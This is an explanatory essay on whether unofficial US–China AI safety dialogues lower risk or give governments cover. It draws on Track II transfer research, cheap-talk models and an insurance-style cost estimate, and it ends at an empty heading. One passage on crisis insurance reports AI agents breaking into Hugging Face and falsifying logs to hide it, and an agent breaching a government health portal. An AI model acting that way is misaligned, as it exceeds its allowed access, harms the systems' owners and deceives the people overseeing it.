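# Whether unofficial AI safety dialogues reduce risk or mainly provide cover

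## What unofficial AI safety dialogues are and what the dispute is about

Unofficial AI safety dialogues are private meetings in which scientists, former officials and think-tank experts from rival states discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. Most of them bring together Chinese and American participants, because companies in those two countries build most of the leading systems. The talks cover AI-assisted cyberattacks, terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons, the use of AI in nuclear command, and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. The oldest series dates from 2019, and several more began in 2023.

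Organisers and some former diplomats think the meetings lower the risk of a catastrophe at very little cost. Critics think the meetings mainly let everyone involved look responsible.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I talks, officials speak for their governments. The United States and China held their first Track I talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments met a Chinese delegation from five government bodies and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).

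The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defines Track II dialogue in *Topics for Track IIs* as non-governmental, informal and unofficial contact between private citizens or groups. The standard AI example is the long series of meetings between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Track 1.5 dialogue also includes serving officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity. One example is a meeting that the Asia Society, an American non-profit, co-hosted in Beijing in August 2026. "Unofficial dialogue" covers both Track II and Track 1.5.

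The labels describe participants' formal status, which can be very different from how close they are to power. Around the time of the Geneva talks in May 2024, American and Chinese experts also met in Thailand for a Track II session on AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the participants as influential people with close government ties. A retired general who still has friends in the Pentagon counts as a private citizen, as does a professor at a Chinese state university whose institute advises a ministry.

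### The main dialogues

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a dialogue on AI in national security in October 2019. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) counts nine rounds by February 2024. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024), Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl write that two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund the dialogue and that the teams meet quietly in neutral countries. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), reports twelve rounds and delegations of nearly 40 experts.

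The two teams' published work is modest, and their main joint product is a glossary, which they released in August 2024 and last updated in January 2026. The first six terms included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". The teams set the published definitions of each government's agencies side by side, without trying to write common ones, so that a negotiator can see where the same word has different meanings.

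The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more of a scientists' forum. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, convened them with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a US-based organisation, runs the series. Li lists five sessions, the first at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, then others in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants usually issue a joint statement. At the Beijing session in March 2024, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Beijing Academy of AI, 24 technical and governance experts signed one, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI. The statement proposed "red lines", meaning capabilities or behaviours that should be prohibited in any AI system. Li says private philanthropy funds Track II work on AI in general,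 and names Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, alongside Berggruen and Minderoo.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that has run exchanges since 1972, holds a digital economy dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund in which AI is only part of the agenda. The eighth round, held in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, a year after the seventh, also covered semiconductors and wireless networks. The discussions are off the record, but the organisers publish a good deal afterwards. The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) names every delegate and makes recommendations to both governments. Among other things, it recommends that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres and that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on "loss of control". Eight Americans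 took part, most of them from business, consulting or universities, and the Chinese delegation was about twice as large. The circle of participants in such dialogues is fairly small. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS, for example, was on the Chinese list and also takes part in the Brookings dialogue.

The Asia Society meeting is different because its Chinese co-host is the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The two organisations set it up in 2023, met again in June 2024 and held the third round in Beijing on 25 August 2026. About 40 people attended, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run outlet. They discussed political trust and trade as well as AI. The article mentions officials from Chinese government departments and local governments, but only "strategic and business circles" on the American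 side. A meeting can qualify as Track 1.5 even if most or all of the serving officials come from one country.

AI companies have also held their own talks. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from the North American AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) relayed that the Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. Governments knew about the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. According to DailyAI's summary of the same report, the big Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and Google DeepMind was briefed but did not join. So American companies that build frontier AI (the most capable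 general-purpose systems) were talking mostly to Chinese academics, not to their direct competitors.

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. It counts each series once, so IDAIS is one dialogue even though it had already met twice. Only two dealt mainly with frontier AI safety and governance. Most participants across the eight were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists or people from industry. By comparison, Concordia put the number of US–China dialogues on all subjects at more than 40.

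By September 2026 the figure in circulation was twelve "Track IIs" between China and the West that deal with AI safety risks. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, attributes this count to Concordia in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* but does not list the dialogues. The earlier total of eight covered every AI-focused dialogue, including Track 1.5, and the later count may follow a narrower or looser rule, so it is uncertain whether the total grew. The figures also do not show that safety dialogues grew from two to twelve. Concordia has a stake in the field it measures, because it hosts forums and partners with Western institutes.

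### The official events

Four official events serve as reference points for nearly every argument about the unofficial meetings.

- **14 May 2024, Geneva.** The first official US–China talks on AI, which President Biden and President Xi had agreed to hold when they met in California in November 2023. American envoys raised China's "misuse of AI" and Chinese envoys complained of US "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*.
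- **16 November 2024, Lima.** Biden and Xi agree that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **13–15 May 2026, Beijing.** President Trump and Xi agree to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.
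- **Late September 2026, Washington.** Trump and Xi meet again and finish without a formal AI agreement, though US officials announce plans for a line on which to report AI incidents, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) describe in *Before the first AI crisis*. By Washington's account, which the Hungarian news site Infostart relayed in *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), the two sides also agreed to start a dialogue on AI's dangers and benefits.

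### The case for the meetings and the case against

Supporters argue that officials are poorly placed to explore new ideas, because an official who floats an idea half commits a government to it and most officials lack the time to develop one. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in government and now takes part in the Brookings dialogue, made both points in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He argued that experts outside government can spend a hundred hours on a question while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Officials can then take up the good ideas, and nobody loses face over the bad ones.

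Sarah Beran has described unofficial dialogues helping official negotiations. She was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after Beijing cut off military-to-military talks in 2022. She told NPR, in a story KPBS carried as *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, that her side "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how to resume the talks, then took the results back into formal negotiation. Her account carries more weight than most because she was in government, receiving those results, at the time, but it concerns military communications rather than AI.

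In October 2025, delegates to the National Committee's dialogue agreed that Track II had become "often" the only functioning venue for substantive exchange. The supporters' strongest argument is that the meetings cost a few flights and hotel rooms, continue when relations between governments break down, and occasionally give officials an idea or a contact that lowers the chance of a disaster. Since the disaster could be enormous, they consider occasional success enough to justify the meetings.

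Critics claim that the talks give governments cover for inaction, which is a stronger charge than that talk is useless. Kimmel, who favours cooperation, reports that one hawkish camp in Washington thinks China gains from drawn-out official talks because they stall changes to the status quo. He adds that both governments may "want to talk but do nothing", whether because they need an item for a summit document, want to look like a responsible power, or hope to delay binding rules. Unofficial meetings serve all three purposes at least as well, since the participants can't commit their governments to anything.

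On this view, a dialogue can do harm even when every participant is sincere. It can lend standing to institutions that do not deserve it. IAPS lists as possible downsides that participants might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or accidentally reveal capabilities. Above all, a dialogue can relieve pressure on governments to talk, because a legislator who hears that top scientists from both countries are already meeting may feel less need to ask why the two governments are not. The strongest version of the critics' claim is therefore that the meetings make a serious agreement less likely, and would do so even if they cost nothing.

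Much of the testimony in favor of the dialogues comes from people who run or attend them. It shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, since few others know what happened at the meetings, but claims about the dialogues' influence need some outside check.

### Cover for governments, companies and participants

A dialogue provides cover when it lets a government, a company or a participant appear to address a risk without changing what they do. Showing this requires different evidence for governments, companies and participants.

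A dialogue gives a government cover when officials can point to the meetings instead of adopting a policy. The deniability that Edelman values also makes this easy, because officials can welcome a dialogue in public and ignore everything its members recommend. Showing that this has happened would require comparing what a government said about the meetings with what it did about the risk through its testing rules, negotiating positions and budget.

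A company would gain a reputation for taking catastrophic risk seriously while its training runs and product launches go ahead on schedule. The 2023 Geneva meetings, the most obvious candidate, fit this charge rather badly. Companies that want public credit for an event don't usually keep it secret, and these talks stayed out of the press until the Financial Times learned of them. The talks could still have earned the companies goodwill with the governments that knew.

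Participants can benefit too, though people in the field talk about this less. A seat at a dialogue brings access and status, and an institute can show a joint statement to a funder whether or not any official reads it. None of this requires bad faith. Edelman says that nobody wants to have a conversation for its own sake, and most of his colleagues would probably agree, but people can sincerely want results and still keep meeting for years without getting any.

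### What would have happened without the meetings

Both claims compare the world as it is with one in which the meetings never took place. Suppose that experts agree on something in private and two presidents announce it a year later. The experts reduced risk only if, without them, the presidents would have announced nothing, something weaker, or the same thing later. Similarly, cover does harm only if the government or company would otherwise have come under pressure and acted.

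The nuclear agreement of November 2024 shows how hard the dispute is to settle. Hass and Kahl had written seven months earlier that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams shared the view that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in Track II talks on military AI, told NPR that the leaders' agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue". The order of events fits his account, but it would fit equally well if both governments already favored human control for their own reasons and the experts on each side knew it.

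Both sides can also cite the long gap in official talks between May 2024 and May 2026. Unofficial meetings continued throughout. To a supporter, they were the one channel that stayed open; to a critic, they were the reason neither government felt any urgency to talk. The critic's reading is harder to sustain because the gap has other plausible causes that would have existed without Track II dialogues. Hass called the 2024 Geneva talks "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, and Li describes how Washington turned from AI governance to deregulation within weeks of Trump's return to office in January 2025.

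Both claims can also be true of the same meeting. One government may gain a useful idea from it while the other uses it as a substitute for policy. Which effect is stronger can depend on official relations. When the governments are not speaking, an unofficial meeting can displace little negotiation. Once they have agreed to talk, as they did in May 2026, experts have a better chance of being heard, but officials who would rather not negotiate may also use unofficial meetings to avoid official talks.

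## How a meeting without authority could change what governments do

Nobody at a Track II meeting can sign a treaty, set a testing rule or order a company to stop training a model, so the meeting can lower risk only if something said there reaches people who can. Researchers who study unofficial diplomacy use the term "transfer" for the movement of ideas, contacts or knowledge from an unofficial meeting into official decisions.

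In *International AI safety dialogues*, IAPS's guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected two main benefits from meetings of American and Chinese AI scientists. People with influence over AI would understand the dangers better, and the meetings might help lead to treaties or other formal cooperation. The researchers also suggested that developers in each country may skip safety measures because they assume developers in the other won't match them. A published summary showing that experts on both sides are worried could weaken that assumption without any official being involved. There was little research on AI dialogues in 2023, so they relied on handbooks of Track II practice, their own experience and a few older cases, chiefly the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear arms control from 1957.

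### Four routes into government

The simplest route is for a participant to come home and tell an official what the other side's experts think. For this to change a decision, the participant must have understood the other side correctly, still believe what they learned some weeks later and be willing to repeat it. The official must trust the participant and have a decision to make. Rouhana, who ran workshops for high-ranking Israelis and Palestinians with Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, writes in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (2000) that participants partly "unlearned" their insights once they were back among their own people and the daily news. He also expected many of them to water down what they reported, for fear of seeming to side with the enemy.

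Americans who attended AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 returned to a similar climate. By September the Trump administration was accusing Chinese companies of stealing American technology by training their systems on the outputs of American models. According to an NPR story that KPBS carried, some participants also find this administration less engaged with the dialogues than earlier ones, so officials may not listen even to an accurate report of the talks.

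Participants can also take ideas into government by getting jobs there or joining a negotiating team. They can then act on the ideas themselves instead of having to persuade a busy official. But this is slow, and it depends on appointments that organisers don't control. An American expert may wait years for a president willing to appoint them, and must then follow instructions. It also works badly if only one side does it. In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (2009), the political scientist Esra Çuhadar examined four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem and reported that a lopsided movement of people and ideas into the official talks was a barrier to transfer. US–China dialogues are likely to have this problem, since Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American participants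 do.

Joint papers can give officials wording when they need it at short notice. Before a summit, staff on both sides look for language that the other government might accept, and a text that experts from both countries have agreed on is a reasonable place to start. Timing is mostly luck. Rouhana describes a "latency effect", in which governments may dismiss a proposal and come back to it years later, after the leadership or the balance of power changes. The political scientist Alexander George compared such proposals to a capital investment, though Rouhana adds that the return can be nil. A paper is no use to a negotiator if it is so vague that anyone could have signed it. Officials who don't have time to develop ideas may also not have time to read the paper.

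Finally, officials can use a meeting to test an idea that they aren't ready to endorse publicly, as Beran's team did when it wanted to restore military talks with Beijing. The team explored at what level the two militaries might talk and what they might discuss. At their 2023 summit in California, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the contacts.

The Chinese participants have to suspect that the White House is interested, since otherwise their answer is just one group of scholars replying to another. But the hint must be weak enough for the White House to disown. A government may mistake a professor's enthusiasm for an offer if the hint is too strong, or miss a real offer if it is too weak. Beran's side also wanted the military talks to resume before anyone proposed anything. A dialogue can help a government that wants a deal find out which deals are available, but persuading a reluctant government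 to want one is much harder.

Guest and colleagues warn of other harms besides leaks of technical knowledge. Participants might come home more excited about what powerful AI could do than worried about its dangers. They might also lose influence, if outsiders think they have been consorting with a rival or officials think they have been running their own foreign policy. President Johnson's administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared being criticized for dealing with communist stooges. The suggested precautions include sticking to conceptual questions and avoiding a focus on military uses. These seem sensible, but a conceptual discussion gives an official less to act on.

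### What studies of transfer have found

The best-known success is the 1993 Oslo Accord, which began as unofficial meetings between Israeli academics and affiliates of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Kelman's workshops were a separate effort and used a method he calls "interactive problem solving" in *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*. He argued in 1995 that they had contributed to Oslo by preparing people who could negotiate, producing information and ideas, and creating a political atmosphere in which a new relationship was possible.

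Rouhana, his own collaborator, saw "no clear empirical evidence" for these claims. The Israeli government had strategic reasons to negotiate anyway, since the Gulf War had weakened the PLO and the Soviet Union had collapsed. Rouhana suggests, more modestly, that years of meetings had produced a group of Israelis who favoured talks, and that the government could draw on them once it had decided to negotiate.

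Comparative studies are scarce. According to Çuhadar and Dayton's summary in *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (2012), Ronald Fisher compared nine long, violent conflicts that had unofficial workshops and concluded that the workshops often helped the wider peace effort. Because all nine had workshops, the comparison can't show how similar conflicts fared without them.

Çuhadar and Dayton themselves listed 79 Israeli–Palestinian initiatives between 1992 and 2004, interviewed 19 practitioners and held two workshops with ten more at each. Almost half of the initiatives (38) brought together elites or professionals to produce something that negotiators could use, which makes them the nearest relatives of the AI dialogues. Organisers who wanted to influence officials had five methods:

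- sending recommendations or information to decision-makers
- choosing the "right" participants
- involving foreigners who might have leverage
- giving the group a standing role, such as advising on policy
- lobbying.

Most organizers of unofficial dialogues relied on choosing the right participants. Most had only vague notions of how those participants would change anything, and most showed little interest in learning how official decision-making works. Influential participants weren't enough by themselves. Direct contact with the official mediators and negotiators seemed to work best, along with getting participants into the formal talks, often as advisers.

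An Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit in 2000. The mediators tried some of its ideas in the negotiations. The summit failed, so even ideas that reach negotiators may not produce an agreement.

Çuhadar's study of four initiatives also found that they affected the process of negotiation, through what people learned, more than its outcome. She found only one case where an initiative's work successfully carried over into an outcome. In that case, the organisers had carried out their strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and the political will existed. If this pattern holds for AI, the dialogues are more likely to produce better-prepared negotiators than new agreements, though there were no AI negotiators to prepare during the two-year gap in official talks.

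These are studies of a territorial conflict between two peoples, and AI policy may work differently. *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's study for the research organisation RAND, is closer in subject because it covers dialogues on arms control and security in the Middle East and South Asia. Kaye separates the socialisation of participants, who learn to think about security in more cooperative terms, from the filtering of ideas into debate at home and from any impact on policy. The distinction is useful because a dialogue can change how its participants think without ever affecting policy. She also discusses limits outside the meeting room, including domestic politics and regional relations.

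### Why the effects are hard to measure

Ideally, researchers would randomly assign some experts to a dialogue and others to none, then compare what their governments did, but nobody can do this with participants such as retired generals. Even measuring participants' attitudes is awkward, because they dislike being research subjects and organisers promise them confidentiality.

Rouhana describes how, each year from 1984 to 1988, Bargal and Bar compared Arab and Jewish high-school students who had attended workshops with students who had not. Attitudes moved in the hoped-for direction in some years and in the opposite direction in others. Bargal and Bar concluded that political events might matter more than the workshops, although they suspected that their questionnaires had missed some of the change.

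Rouhana thinks practitioners tend to overestimate their impact, partly because they have careers and grants to protect. Facilitators also see the conflict mainly through the workshop, so they can easily report that the two sides trust each other more when only the dozen people in the room do. Participants may inflate the results to justify the time they spent. The people who run the workshops have also written much of the research. Kaye observed in her earlier *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* that the literature was mostly limited to the field of conflict resolution.

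Researchers also have to decide what to count. Peter Jones, a practitioner and scholar, doubts in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that any definition of Track II will adequately cover all cases, and an average over scientists' conferences, peace workshops and back channels would not mean much. The result also depends on when they count. Hass says that progress in the Brookings dialogue is "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden gains. That may well be true, but it also lets an organiser describe any run of unproductive meetings as groundwork. These difficulties persist despite more research. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023), which covers the wars in Yemen and Syria, still has an appendix on the problems of tracking transfer.

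### When costless talk carries information

Because results are hard to measure, it is worth asking how much participants from rival states can learn from each other in theory. Their statements are mostly cheap talk, meaning that they require no sacrifice from the speaker and aren't binding. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models a speaker who knows something a listener doesn't and sends a message the listener can't check before acting. Both care about the action, but they would not choose quite the same one. In this model, the closer their preferences are, the more precise the speaker's messages can be. If their preferences are too far apart, the listener learns nothing.

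Suppose an American expert knows how dangerous a certain kind of AI system is on a scale from 0 to 100. A Chinese official, who considers every value equally likely, wants precautions that match the danger, so a danger of 40 calls for 40 points of precaution. The expert wants China to take 10 points more than that. Each is worse off the further China's precautions are from the level they want, in proportion to the square of the gap. The official then can't trust exact reports. If the official believed them, the expert would add 10 to every number. The official would expect this and subtract 10, so the expert would add more.

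A rougher report can still be credible if the expert says only "low" for any danger below 30 and "high" for anything above. The official responds with the middle of the range, which is 15 points of precaution for "low" and 65 for "high". If the true danger is 20, the expert would like 30 points of precaution. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the expert does best by truthfully saying "low". If the danger is 50, the expert would like 60 and truthfully says "high". If the levels of precaution they wanted differed by 25 points or more, the official would learn nothing even from these two words. If they wanted the same level, the expert could report the exact number and the official could believe it.

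The American and Chinese governments have similar interests in preventing terrorists from misusing AI. Neither gains if a terrorist group uses AI to make a pathogen, and Edelman says Chinese participants are among those who have raised this as a real concern. A Chinese scientist who warns that a particular safeguard is easy to defeat has little reason to lie, so an American can reasonably act on the warning. The two sides' interests still differ somewhat. The warning might reveal something about Chinese systems, and an American might exaggerate the danger of freely downloadable models in the hope that China will restrict its own companies.

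Limits on training compute, the processing power used to train a model, are much harder. A government that wants to lead in AI does best if its rival observes the limit and it does not. Sincere and insincere governments would therefore both say "We would stop at this threshold", so the listener learns almost nothing from hearing it. In September 2026 American AI companies pushed for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and NPR reported that this "did not go over well in China". China sees itself as the underdog in AI, according to Shanahan, and Beijing had already accused Washington of trying to hold it back. Chinese listeners could therefore easily attribute the proposal to American self-interest. On a subject like this, governments need verification or actions that an insincere party would be unlikely to take.

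A defender of Track II could reply that the model is too pessimistic. It treats preferences as fixed, but socialisation, as Kaye describes it, changes how people understand their interests. A Chinese official who comes to believe that a runaway AI system would threaten China as much as America has moved closer to the American position on compute. Participants also meet repeatedly, so someone who exaggerates one year may not be believed the next. And scientists can bring experiments that others can repeat, which isn't cheap talk. These are good reasons to expect more from a long-running scientific dialogue than from a single meeting of strategists.

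On the other hand, participants still have to relay what they learned to officials at home. An official who thinks the experts at such meetings want cooperation for its own sake will discount their reports, however honest the exchange abroad was.

### Deniability and proof

When Hass put the sceptics' case to him in July 2026, Edelman made a fairly modest defence. He accepted that people outside government "are not the government" and said that a Track II can never claim more access than a Track I, but can hope to give officials better ideas than they would otherwise have. He compared it to a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity that he had been involved in for years. The experts worked out common understandings, and governments could then adopt some of them or walk away, as they can with a Track II.

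The comparison slightly overstates the case for Track II. Governments nominate the members of such UN groups, and when the members agree they publish a report, so outsiders can see what governments later took from it. Many unofficial dialogues don't publish a comparable report.

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, regards that as an advantage. She took part in several of the summer's AI dialogues in China and called them "very substantive". She told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't feel they have to reach a public consensus. This is plausible, since participants don't have to defend awkward remarks at home. But privacy only makes it safer to be honest. A participant who would gain from misleading the other side can still do so just as well, perhaps with less risk of being caught.

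Privacy also limits how a dialogue can influence government, because a group that produces no agreed text can't supply officials with wording. The most candid dialogues therefore have to rely on briefings, appointments and deniable tests, which leave the least evidence.

The main weakness in the defence is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a dialogue influenced a government. Officials who adopt an idea from a dialogue have good reason to present it as their own, and those who ignore it have no reason to mention it. Guest and colleagues recommend that participants be free to use what they hear but not to say who said it. They think the gain in candour justifies this rule for dialogues among AI scientists, but they acknowledge that confidentiality can reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways". The "total deniability" that Edelman offers governments also protects both organisers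 who claim quiet influence and critics who say a meeting achieved nothing, since neither claim is easy to disprove.

Outsiders learn more when an official gives up deniability after a negotiation ends, as Beran did. Organisers could also make their claims easier to check by depositing dated records of their proposals in an archive, to be opened after ten or twenty years. Historians could then see whether a proposal came before the policy that resembles it. They would still have to work out whether officials would have thought of it anyway.

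## The argument that dialogue is cheap insurance against a crisis

Some supporters treat the meetings as insurance, which avoids the difficulty of proving that they have already worked. A dialogue that has never changed a policy may still be worth keeping for what it would do in an emergency, just as fire insurance is worth having even if the house never burns down. Experts who have met for years know whom to call on the other side and understand what their counterparts mean by the terms they use. Dylan Welch makes a similar case for official channels in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, where he argues that Washington and Beijing should start building them before they need them.

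Such an emergency became easier to picture in the summer of 2026. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told VOA that the two governments would probably care most about incidents that cause grave physical damage or economic loss, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. If the hospital were in Shanghai and the agent came from an American company, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers, quite possibly before anyone in Washington knew.

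An American could then call and say that it was an accident. But an attacker would say the same, so the caller would need to offer something that Chinese engineers could check, such as the network addresses the agent was using or a way to shut it down. A long acquaintance helps because a Chinese expert who has found the caller honest for years is more likely to pass the information on quickly.

### What the insurance might be worth

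The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates for any of them. Suppose that:

- a serious cross-border AI crisis has a 5% chance of happening each year
- official channels fail in 50% of such crises
- when they fail, someone can use an unofficial contact 20% of the time
- using the contact has a 5% chance of averting a loss of $1 trillion.

Multiplying the four percentages gives a 1 in 4,000 chance each year that an unofficial contact averts the loss, so the expected benefit is $250 million a year.

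The meetings cost far less than that. If each dialogue costs half a million dollars a year for travel, interpreters and staff, which is a guess, the twelve that Concordia reportedly counts would cost $6 million a year. They would be worth this cost even if the contacts were usable in only about one in 200 of the crises in which official channels failed. Their expense is therefore not a serious objection to the insurance argument.

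But the benefit is very sensitive to the third number. If people can use the contacts 2% of the time instead of 20%, the expected benefit falls to $25 million. That is still more than the assumed cost of the meetings, but a fairly small indirect harm would be enough to cancel it. If the dialogues create a 1% yearly chance of losing an official agreement worth $30 billion, perhaps because a leaked remark embarrasses a government during a negotiation, the expected loss is $300 million a year. That is more than even the $250 million benefit expected at 20%. People would have to be able to use the contacts 24% of the time for the benefit to match the loss. Any leak of sensitive technical information would add to the loss.

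The $30 billion figure has a rough counterpart in the trade talks. The two governments have set up a board to work out tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agreement is worth much less than the goods it covers. If the cut were ten percentage points, importers would save about $3 billion a year in each country, and a 1% chance of losing both savings would be an expected loss of $60 million. That is more than the benefit in the pessimistic case and much less than the benefit in the optimistic one. A 1% chance also seems high. The official talks that China has broken off stopped after political crises, and it is hard to name any that ended because of an unofficial meeting.

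The calculation also values all the dialogues together, so it does little to help a funder decide whether to pay for another. If the same professors and retired officials already meet at several of them, a thirteenth would add few new people to call in a crisis. It would add more if it brought in people who don't attend the existing ones, such as the security staff of Chinese AI companies.

The people who attend may also be too hopeful about the 20%. Kimmel asked some of them, and experts who had taken part in official US–China talks under Obama, Trump and Biden, to rate twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety. The Track II group thought progress was more feasible on nearly every topic. The veterans of official talks gave only two topics better than even odds: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Kimmel asked about negotiations,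 not emergency calls, but people who are optimistic about negotiations are likely to be optimistic about emergency calls too.

### The military talks that stopped in 2022

The best evidence for the insurance argument comes from the break in military contacts that Beran helped to repair. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by suspending several military and law-enforcement dialogues and talks on climate change. Beran's team used Track II meetings to test ideas for resuming the military talks before negotiating officially, and the American and Chinese presidents restored the contacts in November 2023.

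At least some unofficial dialogues continued after Beijing shut the official ones, and the White House found them useful. This is a point in their favour, but restoring the official dialogues took about fifteen months. Beran's account shows that unofficial contacts can help governments restore official ones, but not that they can replace them in an emergency, when the people involved might have only hours.

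In early 2023, during the break, a Chinese balloon that Washington believed was spying crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises, but China's military did not connect the call. Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way during a politically sensitive incident.

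The unanswered call may not be independent of the 2022 suspension. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, Beijing had suspended the hotline after Pelosi's visit. If so, the dispute over Taiwan had already disabled the line when Austin called. Either way, unofficial dialogues were running during those months, and Beran did not tell NPR that any of them helped with the balloon. A useful private call may have gone unreported, but the balloon was the sort of crisis the dialogues are supposed to insure against, and there is no public evidence that they helped.

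UA.News reports that contacts through the restored channel have also been limited since 2023. After the Washington summit of September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. A working group met in Washington on 2–3 November, but the text had stalled by mid-November. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of another South China Morning Post report, describes Beijing as eager to sign while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover. The delay this time was on the American side, whereas in 2023 China's military left Austin's call unanswered.

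### Whether unofficial contacts fail at the same moments

The 20% in the example is the chance that a contact is usable *when official channels have already failed*. Unofficial contacts that work well in most months might still be worth very little if they stop responding in the same crises as the official ones.

Official contact with Beijing has a poor record in crises. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Kimmel adds that China pulled back sharply from official contacts after the bombing, and again after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet. People remember these cases because contact failed, so they don't give a failure rate, but they do suggest that the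 50% in the example is not absurdly high.

Whether an unofficial contact would have done better depends on why the official one failed. Sometimes nobody knows which office to call, or the right official doesn't recognise the caller. A professor at Tsinghua who knows both people could quickly introduce them. At other times Beijing withholds official contact as a protest. Unofficial meetings can continue regardless, as they did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and Beijing may even welcome them because they let it keep talking without appearing to give way.

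The hardest case is when Chinese leaders haven't yet decided what to say. The professor has no position to pass on, and he has good reason not to improvise one with a foreigner during a national security emergency, particularly if he works for a state institution. An American expert would be in less personal danger but might know just as little about what the White House intended. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told NPR in a story carried by KPBS that Track II talks need some government support on both sides to work. He said they can "buy time" but can't fill a vacuum of leadership.

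A 20% chance that the contacts are usable therefore seems defensible for a crisis that lasts months, but 2% is probably closer for one that is over in a day or two. Many of the AI incidents that worry people would be fast, since software can spread through networks in minutes, although a dispute over who was to blame could last much longer.

The dialogues also give American officials knowledge they can use in a crisis even if Beijing doesn't respond. Kennedy says participants gain "a sort of road map" of the other side's views and its likely reactions in different scenarios. Some of this knowledge concerns vocabulary. Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", and Kimmel points out that such words can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. An official who took a Chinese statement about "controllability" in the wrong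 sense could misjudge what Beijing was worried about. The glossary by Brookings and Tsinghua helps officials avoid such mistakes, and it remains available when relations are bad.

This knowledge helps only if it reaches the people making decisions. During a crisis, an official would have to remember that a retired general or think-tank scholar had spent years discussing the subject with Chinese experts, and then call that person. That seems more likely to work than a call to Beijing, because it requires the cooperation of only one government.

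### The AI incident line

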